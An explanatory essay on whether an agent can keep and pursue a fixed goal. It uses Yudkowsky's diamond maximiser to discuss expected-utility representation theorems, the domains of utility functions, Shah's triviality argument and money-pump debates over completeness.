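# Can an agent stably optimise the world for a fixed set of preferences?

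## What exactly is being asked?

In decision theory, an agent is anything that can deliberate and act: usually a person, though a company or a machine may qualify. Much theorising about agents assumes that an agent has a single set of preferences about how the world should be, keeps those preferences for as long as it exists, and acts throughout its life to bring the world into line with them. Such an agent has a fixed goal. This description is familiar enough to pass for a definition of agency, but it combines several separate claims, and it is an open question whether anything could satisfy all of them at once.

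### An agent that wants only diamond

The claims are easier to tell apart with a specific agent as an example. Eliezer Yudkowsky's *Diamond maximizer* (2015) poses the problem of describing a computer program that would turn as much matter as possible into diamond. The program may use unlimited computing power, and the only requirement is that it produce roughly as much diamond as physics allows.

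The goal has an exact definition. A carbon atom is any nucleus with six protons, and the amount of diamond is the number of carbon atoms covalently bonded to exactly four other carbon atoms. The agent's preferences are over histories, which are whole courses of events, rather than over states of the world at one moment. Yudkowsky scores each history by the total time carbon atoms spend bonded this way, summed over all the atoms. A crystal that lasts two thousand years therefore counts twice as much as the same crystal lasting one thousand.

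An earlier wording asked for three neighbours instead of four, and a reader, Malcolm Ocean, questioned it. Carbon atoms with three carbon neighbours make graphite, so an agent that pursued the earlier wording would have filled the universe with graphite. Its goal would still have been fixed, so whether an agent can keep a goal stable is a different problem from whether people can give it the goal they meant.

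Yudkowsky chose diamond because it can be defined in physical terms. If nobody can specify an agent that pursues human values, the only reason might be that those values are complicated. Asking for a diamond maximiser instead rules out that explanation, as well as limited computing power. He thinks the problem is still hard because the agent must keep its goal while reasoning about itself, treat its own computer as a breakable part of the world, build other agents that do what it wants, and keep recognising diamond when its model of physics changes. He called the problem open in 2015, and the current version of the article on the Alignment Forum, a site for AI safety research, still describes it that way.

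### Preferences, utilities and a choice between furnaces

To prefer one thing to another is to rank it higher, but philosophers and economists disagree about what the ranking consists of. On the "revealed preference" view, popular among economists, an agent's preferences are just its choices or its dispositions to choose, so a diamond maximiser that reliably produces diamond prefers diamond. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory*, most philosophers and decision theorists instead take a preference to be a judgement that explains the choice. On that view, whether the machine prefers diamond also depends on what goes on inside it.

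A utility function assigns numbers to outcomes so that higher numbers go to more preferred outcomes. When an agent does not know what its action will lead to, it needs a way of combining those numbers with probabilities. The usual rule is to choose the action with the highest expected utility, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* defines as

EU(A) = Σ P(o, given A) × U(o)

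The expected utility of action A is the sum of the utilities of its possible outcomes o, each multiplied by the probability that A leads to it.

Suppose the diamond maximiser can build one of two furnaces. Furnace A yields 5 tonnes of diamond for certain. Furnace B yields 10 tonnes with probability 0.6 and nothing with probability 0.4. All the diamond will last equally long, so the agent's utility is proportional to the weight, and we can measure it in tonnes. The expected utility of A is 5 and that of B is 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6, so the diamond maximiser builds B.

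A more cautious agent also prefers more diamond to less, but its utility is the square root of the number of tonnes. For this agent, A is worth about 2.24 and B is worth 0.6 × 3.16, or about 1.90, so it builds A. Both agents rank 10 tonnes above 5 and 5 above nothing, but they choose differently. Saying that an agent prefers more diamond to less therefore doesn't fully describe its goal, because its choices under uncertainty also depend on the distances between the utilities.

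### The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem

For the diamond maximiser the numbers come from a stipulation. For other agents they have to come from somewhere else, and in 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern showed how to recover them from preferences alone. They considered preferences over lotteries. A lottery is an option that leads to various prizes with known probabilities, and a prize may be another lottery. They required four things of the preferences, known as axioms:

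- Completeness: given any two lotteries, the agent prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
- Transitivity: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, and C at least as good as B, it finds C at least as good as A.
- Continuity: if B lies between A and C in the agent's ranking, then some lottery between A and C is exactly as good as B in its eyes.
- Independence: if the agent finds B at least as good as A, it still does so after someone mixes the same chance of the same third prize into both.

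The theorem is that an agent's preferences over lotteries satisfy these axioms if and only if there is a utility function on outcomes such that the agent ranks lotteries by their expected utility. The function is unique except for the choice of zero point and unit, which can differ as they do between Celsius and Fahrenheit.

The proof constructs the utility function by assigning 0 to the worst outcome and 1 to the best. By Continuity, every outcome in between has some probability p at which the agent is indifferent between getting that outcome for certain and getting the best outcome with probability p and the worst otherwise. That p is the outcome's utility. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's example, someone likes a holiday in Cardiff best and Amsterdam least, and is indifferent between going to Bangkok and taking a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4 chance of Amsterdam, so Bangkok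 has a utility of 3/4. Independence then lets us replace every prize in a complicated lottery with its equivalent mixture of best and worst, which leaves a single overall chance of the best outcome. That chance is the lottery's expected utility, and the agent prefers the lottery in which it is higher.

The two furnace-builders fit this scheme. If 10 tonnes is the best outcome and nothing is the worst, the diamond maximiser would swap a certain 5 tonnes for any chance of 10 tonnes above 50 per cent, while the cautious agent would need a chance of about 71 per cent. Furnace B offers a 60 per cent chance, so only the maximiser would choose it.

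People do not always conform to the axioms. In a case from the French economist Maurice Allais, there are a hundred numbered tickets. Many people prefer a sure $2,400 to a gamble that pays $2,500 on 33 tickets, $2,400 on another 66 and nothing on the last one. When the prize on those 66 tickets drops to nothing in both options, many of the same people switch to the gamble. Independence rules out this switch, because the 66 tickets pay the same whichever option a person takes. Completeness is also doubtful when preferences range over all kinds of states of affairs, that is, ways the world is or could be. According to the encyclopedia, it is not clear that an agent should be able to compare two more people becoming literate with two more people reaching the age of sixty. The diamond maximiser can compare any two histories by how much diamond each contains. An agent that ranks lotteries by expected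 diamond automatically satisfies all four axioms.

This also limits what the theorem shows. It derives a function that represents an agent's preferences, but does not describe how the agent comes to have those preferences or acts on them. An entry on Encyclopedia.com, also titled *Decision Theory*, says that rational decision makers act as if they maximise expected utility, and need not have the concept. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on rational choice reports that Hampton, Zynda, and Meacham and Weisberg went further, objecting that an agent can be representable by a probability function and a utility function without having them. The same agent can also be represented as having degrees of belief that break the laws of probability and as not maximising expected utility, so something other than its preferences has to favour one description over the rest.

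The axioms also leave out much of the original picture. A prize in a lottery can be anything, including a tonne of diamond or the mere appearance of one on a screen. The preferences are those the agent has at a single moment, so the theorem doesn't show whether it will have the same ones tomorrow. The probabilities are given as part of the lotteries, whereas a real agent has to form its own beliefs. The statistician Leonard Savage filled this last gap in 1954 with a theorem that derives both probabilities and utilities from preferences over acts, but it is also a representation theorem.

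### Five demands on the agent

An agent with a fixed goal therefore needs more than coherent preferences. It must meet five conditions, and the diamond maximiser could fail any one of them.

1. The agent chooses by its beliefs and utilities. A machine fails this if it builds furnaces by routine and would go on building them after learning that they produce no diamond.
2. Its preferences concern the world and not its percepts, a percept being what reaches the agent through its senses or input channel at one step. An agent fails this if it would be just as satisfied with a picture of diamond in front of its camera.
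3. Its preferences do not change. An agent fails this if it wants diamond for a century and then, through some slow drift, comes to want rubies.
4. Its preferences survive learning, self-modification and succession. An agent fails this if it designs a cleverer successor to carry on its work and the successor makes sapphire.
5. Its actions really move the world towards what it prefers. An agent fails this if it wants diamond, plans for diamond, and leaves the universe with no more diamond than there would have been without it.

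Requiring preferences to be about the world restricts how an agent can behave. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* demonstrates this with an agent that can move from any state of the world to any other at every step, but whose policy (its rule for what to do in each situation) is always to stay where it is. If the agent cares only about the final state, staying put is optimal only where no other state is better. Since it stays put everywhere, its policy is optimal only if it values all states equally. The agent might prefer staying still, but that would be a preference about the course of events, not about the final state.

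The standard axioms of decision theory constrain an agent's preferences at one time but leave open how its preferences at different times relate. Strohmaier and Messerli begin *Preference Change* by asking what a change of preference is and whether decision theory can accommodate it. Until these questions are settled, it is not obvious what should count as keeping the same preferences.

Constancy and survival are different demands because they face different threats. The threat to constancy is drift, a change in the utility function itself that nothing in the agent's plans prompts. The threats to survival come from things a capable agent has good reason to do. As it learns, it may find that its old concept of a carbon atom no longer matches anything in its improved physics, even though nobody has touched the utility function. Or it may hand its work to a successor, whose goal is then the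 one that matters. An agent could be safe from drift and still lose its goal in either of these ways.

The last demand is stronger in some versions of the picture than in others. Yudkowsky asks for nearly all the diamond that an agent could physically create. A weaker version requires only that there reliably be more diamond than there would otherwise have been. An argument that establishes the weaker version may not help establish the stronger one.

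### Possible, feasible, likely

Suppose the five demands are clear. There are still three different things that someone might want to know about an agent that meets them.

One question is whether such an agent is possible, meaning that its description is consistent and some world could contain it. Yudkowsky's problem is of this kind, because he allows the program to run on a computer too large to physically exist. He also offers an easier version, the unreflective diamond maximiser, which he still regards as unsolved. This is a Cartesian agent, which stands outside its world and interacts with it only through actions and percepts, and it never faces anyone who can predict its choices. In a comment under Yudkowsky's article, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano doubted that the diamond problem is much easier than the problem people care about. He suggested imagining a world full of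 idealised computers that can answer questions about their own behaviour, so that the agent has to reason about itself but never runs short of computing power.

Feasibility depends on resources. An agent might be possible in principle but need more computation than the universe can supply. Anything someone can build is possible, but a design that needs infinite computing power does not show that anyone could build it. The lack of a design does not show that an agent is impossible either. Nobody has written the diamond maximiser's program, which is evidence that the problem is hard, but only weak evidence that no such program exists unless someone can also explain why every attempt must fail.

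Whether such agents are likely to arise depends on the processes that produce agents, such as evolution, engineering and commerce. Much of the argument about advanced AI concerns this question. Bales, in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation*, examines the argument that we should expect artificial general intelligence to behave as if it maximises expected utility, because otherwise others could lead it through a series of trades to a guaranteed loss. *There are no coherence theorems*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, disputes a similar argument that sufficiently advanced agents will not pursue strategies that are worse for them than an available alternative, and so can be represented as maximising expected utility.

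Even if that argument is sound, its conclusion is only about behaviour that fits a utility function. It doesn't establish whether the preferences concern the world or the agent's percepts, or whether they would survive the next round of training, so it supports only part of the case for an agent like the diamond maximiser. A proof that such an agent is possible wouldn't settle the forecast either. The orthogonality thesis claims that almost any level of intelligence could go with almost any final goal, and someone can accept it while thinking that nobody will ever build a machine whose only goal is diamond.

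## What are preferences over states of affairs?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem does not specify what counts as an outcome. An outcome could be the condition of the world at noon tomorrow, everything that ever happens, or a pattern of light on a camera. To give an agent preferences about the world, we have to choose the domain of its utility function, the set of things the function assigns numbers to. That choice also determines whether calling something a utility maximiser is informative.

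### Five possible domains

Suppose the diamond maximiser keeps its diamond in a vault with a camera inside. Its utility could depend on any of the following.

| Utility depends on | A preference this can express | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| The state at each moment, added up over time | As much diamond as possible for as long as possible | Whether the supply was ever interrupted |
| The final state only | Ten tonnes in the vault at the end of time, whenever they arrived | Everything before the end |
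| The whole history | A vault that has never once been empty | Nothing that happens |
| Percepts | A picture of a full vault on the camera | Whether the vault is full |
| The agent's own actions | Never telling a lie | What the actions lead to |

An agent that sums utility over every moment values diamond that will be gone before the end, unlike an agent that cares only about the final state. But if every state includes the date, such a sum can also represent caring only about the final state, because the utility function can assign zero to every date except the last.

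A sum of values assigned to each moment cannot represent a preference for a vault that is never empty. Suppose the vault is either full or empty on each of two days, and the agent wants it full on both and considers every other history equally bad. Full-then-empty is then no better than empty-then-empty, so a full first day adds nothing to the sum. By the same reasoning, a full second day adds nothing. Two full days therefore have the same total as two empty ones, even though the agent prefers the full days. Only a function on the whole history can represent this preference, unless the state on the second day contains a reliable record of the first.

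A preference about actions can also conflict with a preference about results. Someone who wants there to be fewer lies might tell one to prevent two others, while someone who wants never to lie will refuse. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, decision theory can represent the refusal if the description of an outcome includes who lied, because the agent's own lie is then part of the outcome.

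In the fullest sense, a history includes states, percepts and actions, so a utility function on histories can express every preference in the table. "History" has a narrower meaning in reinforcement learning, the branch of AI in which programs learn from numerical rewards. *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* examines the claim that all goals amount to maximising an expected total of rewards. It starts with preferences over histories instead of assuming rewards that depend only on the latest experience, but its histories contain only observations and actions. Two worlds that produce the same sequence of these count as the same history, even if the vault is full in one and holds a convincing photograph in the other.

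### Savage's acts

Savage's theorem keeps what the agent cares about separate from what it is uncertain about. His "states" are features of the world that the agent cannot control, such as whether it rains. The things it cares about are outcomes, which he called consequences. An act is a function that assigns an outcome to every state, and its expected utility is

U(f) = Σ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f if the state is s.

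In the encyclopedia's example, a walker chooses whether to take an umbrella on a stroll. Suppose the probability of rain is 0.3, and a very comfortable stroll has a utility of 10, a comfortable one 6 and a miserable wet one 0. Leaving the umbrella at home has an expected utility of 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7. Taking it guarantees a comfortable stroll, with a utility of 6, so the walker leaves it at home.

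To derive the numbers from her preferences, Savage needs her to rank every possible act, meaning every function from states to outcomes. With two states and three outcomes there are 3 × 3 = 9 such functions, and seven of them are not among her options. One of the seven assigns the miserable wet stroll to both rain and dry weather.

This is a constant act, which has the same outcome in every state. Savage's scheme relies on constant acts to rank outcomes, although nobody could perform most of them. If the walker prefers one outcome to another, that means she prefers the constant act that produces the first to the constant act that produces the second.

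Describing outcomes more carefully makes the problem worse. Savage assumes that an outcome's value doesn't depend on the state in which it occurs. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so the outcome has to be "I drink lemonade in hot weather" rather than just "I drink lemonade". The agent must then rank an act that produces "I drink lemonade in hot weather" when the weather is cold. Savage's theory requires the agent to rank every function from states to outcomes, which the philosopher John Broome named the Rectangular Field Assumption.

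An agent with preferences over whole histories is the extreme case. A complete history includes whether it rained, so each history is compatible with only one state of the weather. A constant act has the same outcome in every state, so the constant act for a history in which it rained would have to produce that history even in states where it didn't rain.

The assumption can be weakened. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, Bradley obtained a similar theorem by adding structure to the set of options. Gaifman and Liu showed in *A simpler and more realistic subjective decision theory* (2018) that two constant acts are enough if the agent is not indifferent between them and the theory assigns utilities only to gambles with finitely many outcomes. That removes most of the impossible acts but still requires two outcomes that could occur in any state.

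Savage's outcomes can be states of affairs, but his axioms don't require them to be. His theory treats the probabilities of states as independent of what the agent does, so someone deciding whether to give up smoking can't use her lifespan as a state. She has to use some underlying fact that her decision doesn't affect, such as how her body reacts to smoke.

### Jeffrey and Bolker's propositions

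The philosopher Richard Jeffrey avoided these difficulties by making propositions the objects of both belief and desire, so that an agent has preferences between propositions. A proposition is the set of possible worlds in which it is true. "It rains", "the vault is full" and "I take the umbrella" are all propositions, and an act is a proposition that the agent can make true. The mathematician Ethan Bolker proved the central theorem of Jeffrey's theory.

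The desirability of a proposition is an average over the different ways in which it could be true:

Des(p) = Σ Des(pᵢ) × P(pᵢ, given p)

Here the pᵢ are mutually exclusive propositions that together cover every way p could be true. *Bolker-Jeffrey Expected Utility Theory and Axiomatic Utilitarianism* (Broome, 1990) illustrates the formula with a refreshing swim during which the swimmer might get cramp. Suppose the probability of cramp, given that she swims, is 0.1, and the swim has a desirability of −20 with cramp and 10 without it. The desirability of the swim is then 0.1 × (−20) + 0.9 × 10 = 7.

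The −20 is itself an average. If she gets cramp, she might drown. If drowning then has a probability of 0.05 and a desirability of −400, and surviving has a desirability of 0, the average is −20. Bolker's axioms require that every proposition can be divided further in this way. There are no final outcomes whose value is independent of the agent's beliefs, and no proposition is true in only one possible world.

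The central axiom, Averaging, places "p or q" between p and q in the ranking whenever the two exclude each other and the agent prefers one of them. *Subjective Naturalism in Decision Theory* gives the example of someone who prefers the Museum of Jurassic Technology to the Getty Museum. She should rank visiting one or the other below visiting the first for sure and above visiting the Getty for sure. Averaging is much weaker than the Independence axiom because it uses the probabilities the agent actually gives the propositions, so she doesn't have to imagine gambles such as a coin toss that controls tomorrow's weather.

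Of the two schemes, Jeffrey's better fits the phrase "preferences over states of affairs". Its objects of preference are propositions that describe states of affairs, and the agent ranks only those it thinks possible. These propositions can be about the agent itself, which *Subjective Naturalism* counts as an advantage for modelling an agent that is part of the physical world. However, the agent needs probabilities for its own acts, and the philosopher Isaac Levi argued that such probabilities have no sensible interpretation. Causal decision theorists have also objected that Jeffrey's formula can favour an act that is good news but causes nothing good. Broome replies that this may be a problem for a theory of decision, but not for Jeffrey's theory as an account of how an agent values things.

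The theory makes it harder to say what a fixed goal is, because preferences between ordinary states of affairs have to change as beliefs change, even when the goal does not. If the swimmer learns that the water is cold and raises the probability of cramp to 0.3, the desirability of swimming falls to 0.3 × (−20) + 0.7 × 10 = 1, although she still wants the same things from a swim. Similarly, because diamond burns, a full vault becomes less desirable to the diamond maximiser if it learns that the building will probably burn down.

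What stays fixed must therefore be more basic than these preferences. A natural candidate is a function that assigns a desirability to each complete possible world, from which the agent works out the desirability of everything else using its current probabilities. Broome considers complete worlds plausible candidates for outcomes. But Bolker's axioms exclude propositions that are true in only one world, so the agent has no preferences between single worlds from which we could infer this function directly. We may not be able to infer the agent's beliefs from its preferences either, because the same ranking of propositions can fit two probability functions that disagree about which of two propositions is more likely. Determining the probabilities requires more information, such as separate facts about which propositions the agent finds more probable.

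Jeffrey's scheme also doesn't guarantee that the agent cares about the world beyond its own senses and movements, because "The camera shows a full vault" and "I turn the handle to the left" are propositions too.

### Every policy maximises something

A domain as broad as this allows a utility function to fit any behaviour whatever. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, sets out the argument in *Coherence arguments do not entail goal-directed behavior*. Daniel Dewey had used the same construction earlier, in *Learning What to Value*, where he hoped to find some characteristic behaviour shared by all agents that maximise a utility function on their histories. He found that this class contains every agent. The argument has four steps:

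1. Take any agent and write down its policy, including what it would do in situations that never arise.
2. Define a utility function that gives 1 to a history if the agent follows this policy throughout, and 0 to every other history.
3. An agent with this policy is certain to get 1, however the world responds to its actions.
4. No history has a utility above 1, so the policy maximises expected utility.

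Shah's version gives a point for each step at which the action matches the policy, with the same result. He applies it to a robot that constantly twitches and to an agent that always chooses the action whose name starts with A. This version also covers the machine that builds furnaces by routine, which maximises a utility function that rewards it for building those furnaces in that order, even though its beliefs about diamond don't affect what it does.

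The constructed function cannot help us predict the machine, because we would need to know the machine's whole policy to write the function down. Shah concludes that being able to describe an agent as an expected-utility maximiser is not evidence that it has goals. He thinks this holds even for intelligent agents, because part of a machine might forecast the future very accurately without those forecasts affecting its twitching. Shah agrees that nobody would build such a machine, but this does not follow from the mathematics.

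The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem still constrains an agent that starts with probabilities and with preferences over a given set of outcomes. But Shah argues that it constrains the agent little when the outcomes are complete histories and we know only the agent's behaviour.

Philosophers have a similar worry about redescribing outcomes. Allais's gamblers violate Independence if getting nothing is always the same outcome, but not if getting nothing after refusing a guaranteed $2,400 counts as a different outcome, one that includes regret. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, one response is to limit what may go into an outcome, either by preferring simple accounts of the agent's attitudes or by ruling out differences that are unreasonable to care about. Another is to accept that expected utility theory rules out no choices, and to use it to organise descriptions of beliefs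 and desires. On the second response, showing that the theory applies to an agent is not enough to show that the agent has a fixed goal.

### A narrower domain

The triviality argument works because its utility function can reward every action separately. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* prevents this by letting utility depend only on the final state. The agent in its example always stays where it is, but an agent that keeps moving can fail in the same way.

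Imagine a world with three states, A, B and C. At every step an agent can stay where it is or move to either of the other states. Its policy is to cycle from A to B to C and back to A. We want to find a utility function u on final states that makes this policy optimal.

On the last move, an agent in A goes to B when it could have ended in A or C, so u(B) must be at least as high as u(A) and u(C). An agent in B goes to C, so u(C) must be at least as high as the other two. An agent in C goes to A, so the same is true of u(A). Cycling is therefore optimal only if all three utilities are equal, in which case the agent doesn't care where it ends up and every policy is optimal.

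If u(A) = 0, u(B) = 1 and u(C) = 2, an optimal agent moves to C on the last step from wherever it is, whereas a cycling agent that is in C moves to A and loses 2. This loss may not show up in a single run, because it depends on what the agent would do in each state. For example, a cycling agent that starts in A and has two moves ends in C, as an optimal agent would. Earlier moves don't matter in this world, since every state is reachable until the end, so an agent could cycle for a thousand steps and still be optimal if it went to C on the final one.

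The general proof works backwards from the end. The value of a state at any time is the highest final utility that the agent can still reach from it. Suppose that two states each offer a choice between X and Y, and that the policy picks X from one and Y from the other. Both choices are optimal only if X and Y have the same value, in which case the final states that the policy reaches from them must also have the same value. If chains of these equalities connect all the final states, the policy is optimal only for a constant utility function. If they don't, the unconnected groups can always be ranked so that the policy is optimal for a function that isn't constant.

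The proof does not use money pumps, which are series of trades that leave an agent with a guaranteed loss. It also allows for small mistakes. If a policy always comes within some small amount of the best possible result, inconsistent choices imply that the utilities differ by at most that amount.

The restriction on the domain is essential. If the agent can also get a point for each move from A to B, from B to C or from C to A, then its best policy is to cycle. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* concludes from this that the theory constrains agents that act for the sake of something distant from the action itself. It compares these agents' policies to electric fields. Any field is possible with the right arrangement of charges, but the possible fields are much more limited in a region without charges. Similarly, a policy has to satisfy strict conditions if the agent assigns no value to anything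 before the end.

Defining preferences over states instead of histories doesn't guarantee this. Suppose each state in the three-state world also contains a log of the agent's moves. A utility function can then assign 1 to the final state if the log records unbroken cycling and 0 if it doesn't. Cycling is optimal again, even though this function isn't constant. A sufficiently detailed state can carry as much information as a history, and in the real world agents leave many traces of what they have done.

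Histories can also be a useful domain if we ignore most of their details. Yudkowsky's function gives the same utility to any two histories in which carbon atoms spend the same total time bonded as diamond. It can't give a sequence of twitches higher utility unless the twitches change that total. Whether a description is empty or informative therefore depends on which features of the world the function can respond to. Those features can belong to a moment or a whole history. The philosophers Franz Dietrich and Christian List have a general framework of this kind, in which preferences depend on the properties an agent perceives its options to have, and a theorist can state explicitly which properties may count.

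The toy theorem assumes that the agent always knows which state it is in and exactly what each action will do. The proof fails if the agent is uncertain about the current state, because an action may then be worth taking just to store information for later. A commenter also objected that the theorem assumes utilities over outcomes, while the classic theorems derive them from preferences. The toy theorem can show that a policy doesn't fit any final-state goal except indifference, but it gives no reason to expect that a capable agent will have a final-state goal.

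### What would make a real agent a utility maximiser?

All of these results define an agent's utilities by its choices. The AI researcher Richard Ngo argued in 2021 that nobody has explained what it would mean for a real agent to maximise expected utility in any fuller sense. He was commenting on Katja Grace's *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior* (2021), which held that an agent with even weak or confused goals has reason to become an expected-utility maximiser.

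Grace had tried to avoid the triviality argument. She wrote that behaviour isn't coherent just because an observer can make sense of it, since coherence depends on the agent's actual preferences and beliefs. Ngo asked what those preferences are. She tentatively answered that something counts as a preference if it tends to produce actions that favour certain outcomes across a range of circumstances. Ngo pointed out that this also defines preferences by behaviour, so Shah's objection applies to it too.

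Ngo compared utility to health points in computer games. A character dies when its points reach zero, and someone could prove theorems about games in which having more points is always better. Real people also die if they suffer enough damage, but that doesn't mean anyone knows what a person's health points are. Similarly, he thinks talk of expected utility makes a vague idea of goal-directedness look more precise than it is.

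Daniel Kokotajlo replied that health points could be a great discovery. Suppose that doctors could best decide whom to treat first by giving each person a number, that similar injuries lowered it by similar amounts, and that people nearly always died when it reached zero. We would understand health much better than before, even without a definition of damage. Ngo accepted that such numbers might help doctors set priorities, but said they would be a poor guide to building an artificial liver, which requires knowledge of cells and tissues. He thinks that understanding goals likewise requires knowledge of concepts, instincts and desires, and of how they work together in a mind.

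The alignment researcher Adam Shimi was more hopeful. He agreed that a utility function that merely encodes one course of events does not look like a goal. But he expected that assumptions about how agents think would rule out enough utility functions that maximising one of the rest would capture most of what matters about having a goal. Ngo answered that early AI researchers had tried to translate mental concepts into mathematical formulas and had failed badly, though he admitted that the comparison was loose.

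Some defenders of the utility picture still hold that an advanced agent's utilities range over whole trajectories of the world, and that the agent would actually use these utilities in its thinking. They expect its utility function to have a short description. Shah's construction shows that a function exists for the twitching robot, but that function must list every twitch, so they think a process that produces minds would be unlikely to produce it. Shah accepts that the usual arguments work for an agent that cares about something simple, but he objects that they then assume a goal when they were supposed to derive one from intelligence. He and Grace came to largely agree that coherence arguments may push an agent with weak goals towards stronger ones, and that the step from intelligence to weak goals needs separate support.

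Simplicity also depends on the language used for the description. In the discussion below *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem*, one participant argued that any system is an optimiser relative to some code that gives its results short descriptions. Another replied that translating between two general-purpose programming languages adds at most a fixed length to any description, and that no physical system could use a language that needs an astronomically long translation. The first participant was not persuaded, because even a fixed limit can be large enough to change which goals look simple. Neither offered a measure of simplicity that would settle the question for a particular agent.

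Ngo's objection is most serious when we try to find a goal in an agent that already exists, such as an animal or a trained machine. It has less force against an agent whose designers wrote the utility function into its program, because we could point to the function and to the calculation that uses it to compare actions, without inferring either from behaviour. Shah expects that an agent maximising an explicit function would usually pursue recognisable goals, since a function that someone can write out must be fairly simple. The diamond maximiser is meant to be such an agent. Its designers would still have to ensure that the quantity in its program corresponds to actual diamond, which they couldn't establish just by pointing to the line of code that contains it.

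## Do the theorems of rational choice show that such an agent exists?

The von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem gives no reason to think that any agent's preferences satisfy its axioms. Philosophers and AI researchers have argued that a capable agent's preferences would satisfy them, because an agent that violates the axioms will sometimes give up something it values for nothing, and a capable agent would not let this happen. If they are right, every sufficiently capable agent has a utility function, and it may seem to follow that every such agent has a fixed goal.

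### The money pump

The best-known version of the argument defends transitivity. In an example from Bales, an agent prefers a banana to an apple, a carrot to a banana, and an apple to a carrot. Suppose it starts with an apple and 100 pence. A trader offers it a banana for the apple plus a penny, and it accepts. It pays another penny to swap the banana for a carrot, and a third to swap the carrot for an apple. It now has an apple again, but only 97 pence. After 33 rounds it has an apple and one penny.

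The trader needs to charge for only one swap. In the version in Gustafsson's *Money-Pump Arguments* (2022), only the last swap has a fee, and the agent still ends up with what it had at first and less money.

Transitivity rules out more than cycles, however. An agent might prefer a carrot to a banana and a banana to an apple, but be indifferent between a carrot and an apple. Mongin (2012) points out in *The Extended Money Pump Argument* that the classic money pump doesn't cover such cases. A trader can still exploit this agent by paying it to make one of the trades. The agent pays a penny to swap its apple for a banana and another to swap the banana for a carrot. Since it is indifferent between carrot and apple, it then accepts an apple and a penny for the carrot, which leaves it with its original apple and a penny less.

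Another objection, made in *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents*, is that the standard argument treats the agent as if it believed each choice was its last. An agent that saw the fruit trades coming would know that it could end up with the apple for nothing, the banana for a penny, the carrot for two pence, or the apple for three pence. It could reject the last option because the free apple is better. But it would have no favourite among the other three, since it prefers the banana to the apple, the carrot to the banana and the apple to the carrot, even at these prices. It could still choose one and stick to it, which decision theorists call resolute choice. If it chose the carrot, it would then have to refuse the final trade even though it would rather have the apple. Gustafsson devotes a chapter to arguing against resolute choice.

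### From avoiding losses to having a utility function

A strategy is dominated if another available strategy is better in some respect that the agent cares about and worse in none. The general argument's first premise is that an agent is liable to pursue dominated strategies unless we can represent it as maximising expected utility. Its second premise is that sufficiently advanced agents won't pursue dominated strategies. The conclusion is that we can represent sufficiently advanced agents as maximising expected utility. *Math for AI Safety* (Levine 2026) gives a cautious version, in which competition may select for agents that are well modelled as maximisers, because agents with intransitive preferences pay for a series of trades that leaves them where they started.

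The philosopher Elliott Thornley argued in 2023 that no theorem supports the first step. He went through the results that people had cited for it:

| Theorem | What it assumes | What it concludes |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann–Morgenstern, Savage, Bolker–Jeffrey | Preferences that satisfy certain axioms | The preferences fit an expected-utility formula |
| Dutch book theorems | Degrees of belief that break the laws of probability | Some set of bets guarantees the agent a loss |
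| Cox's theorem | Degrees of belief that satisfy certain axioms | The beliefs behave like probabilities |
| Complete class theorem | Complete and transitive preferences, and a policy that no other policy dominates | The policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities |

Only the complete class theorem shows that an agent that avoids dominated strategies maximises expected utility, and it assumes that the agent's preferences are complete. Money pumps might justify that assumption, but Gustafsson's money pumps for the other axioms also assume completeness. The argument therefore depends on finding a separate money pump for completeness.

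### The egg and the album

Thornley argues that an agent's preferences can be incomplete even though it will choose one of two options when it has to, because there are two ways to lack a preference. Someone who is indifferent between two pots of ten dollars will prefer either pot if we add a dollar to it. But a woman who has no preference between a Fabergé egg and her long-lost wedding album may still have none if we add a dollar to the egg. In that case she has what Thornley calls a preferential gap, and her preferences are incomplete.

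Call the egg A, the egg with a dollar A+, and the album B. She prefers A+ to A, and B is comparable to neither. The philosopher Ruth Chang suggested a pump for such preferences:

1. The woman has A+, and a trader offers her B for it. She doesn't prefer A+ to B, so she may accept.
2. The trader then offers her A for B. She doesn't prefer B to A, so she may accept again.

If she accepts both offers, she has paid a dollar to get her own egg back. But her preferences permit these trades without requiring them, whereas the agent with the fruit preferred every trade it made. Thornley therefore proposes that she never choose an option worse than one she has already turned down. She turned down A+ when she took B, and A is worse than A+, so she refuses to trade B for A. She ends up with B, which is not worse than A+. Since she doesn't prefer A to B, refusing doesn't go against her preferences.

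Thornley also argues that the rule will never make her choose against her preferences. Suppose she has turned down X and now has to choose between Y and Z. The rule excludes Y because it is worse than X, so she has to take Z. This would go against her preferences if she liked Z less than Y. But then, by transitivity, both options would be worse than X. If she had known which offers were coming and predicted her own choices, she would have kept X.

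The proof assumes that her strict preferences are transitive, that she knows the trades in advance and that she can reason backwards from the last trade. Thornley defends the last two assumptions by arguing that a loss due to ignorance or poor reasoning need not mean her preferences are defective. In a later discussion, he became less confident that advanced artificial agents would know beforehand what trades they would face.

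### Can anyone repair the theorem?

Yudkowsky replied that whenever the agent couldn't compare two goods, he would swap them in whichever direction helped him complete a cycle. Thornley answered that the rule allows the agent to refuse. Yudkowsky then compared the agent to a rock, which also avoids dominated strategies, but only because it has no preferences to frustrate. He wanted an example of something that powerfully steers the future, avoids dominated strategies and can't be described as a maximiser. Thornley pointed out that a rock can count as indifferent between everything, which would make its preferences complete. The woman with the egg, unlike the rock, has preferences and acts on them.

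Shah disputed Thornley's claim that there are no coherence theorems by proving one. Suppose an agent has a price for moving from any possible world to any other, and never pays more than it receives on a round trip. Then if it would pay to move from world 1 to world 2, and from 2 to 3, it would demand money to go from 3 back to 1. Thornley accepted the proof but said that it only rules out cycles and doesn't produce a utility function. Shah noted that the theorem assumes completeness, because the agent has a price for every pair of worlds. It also assumes that these prices don't change over time.

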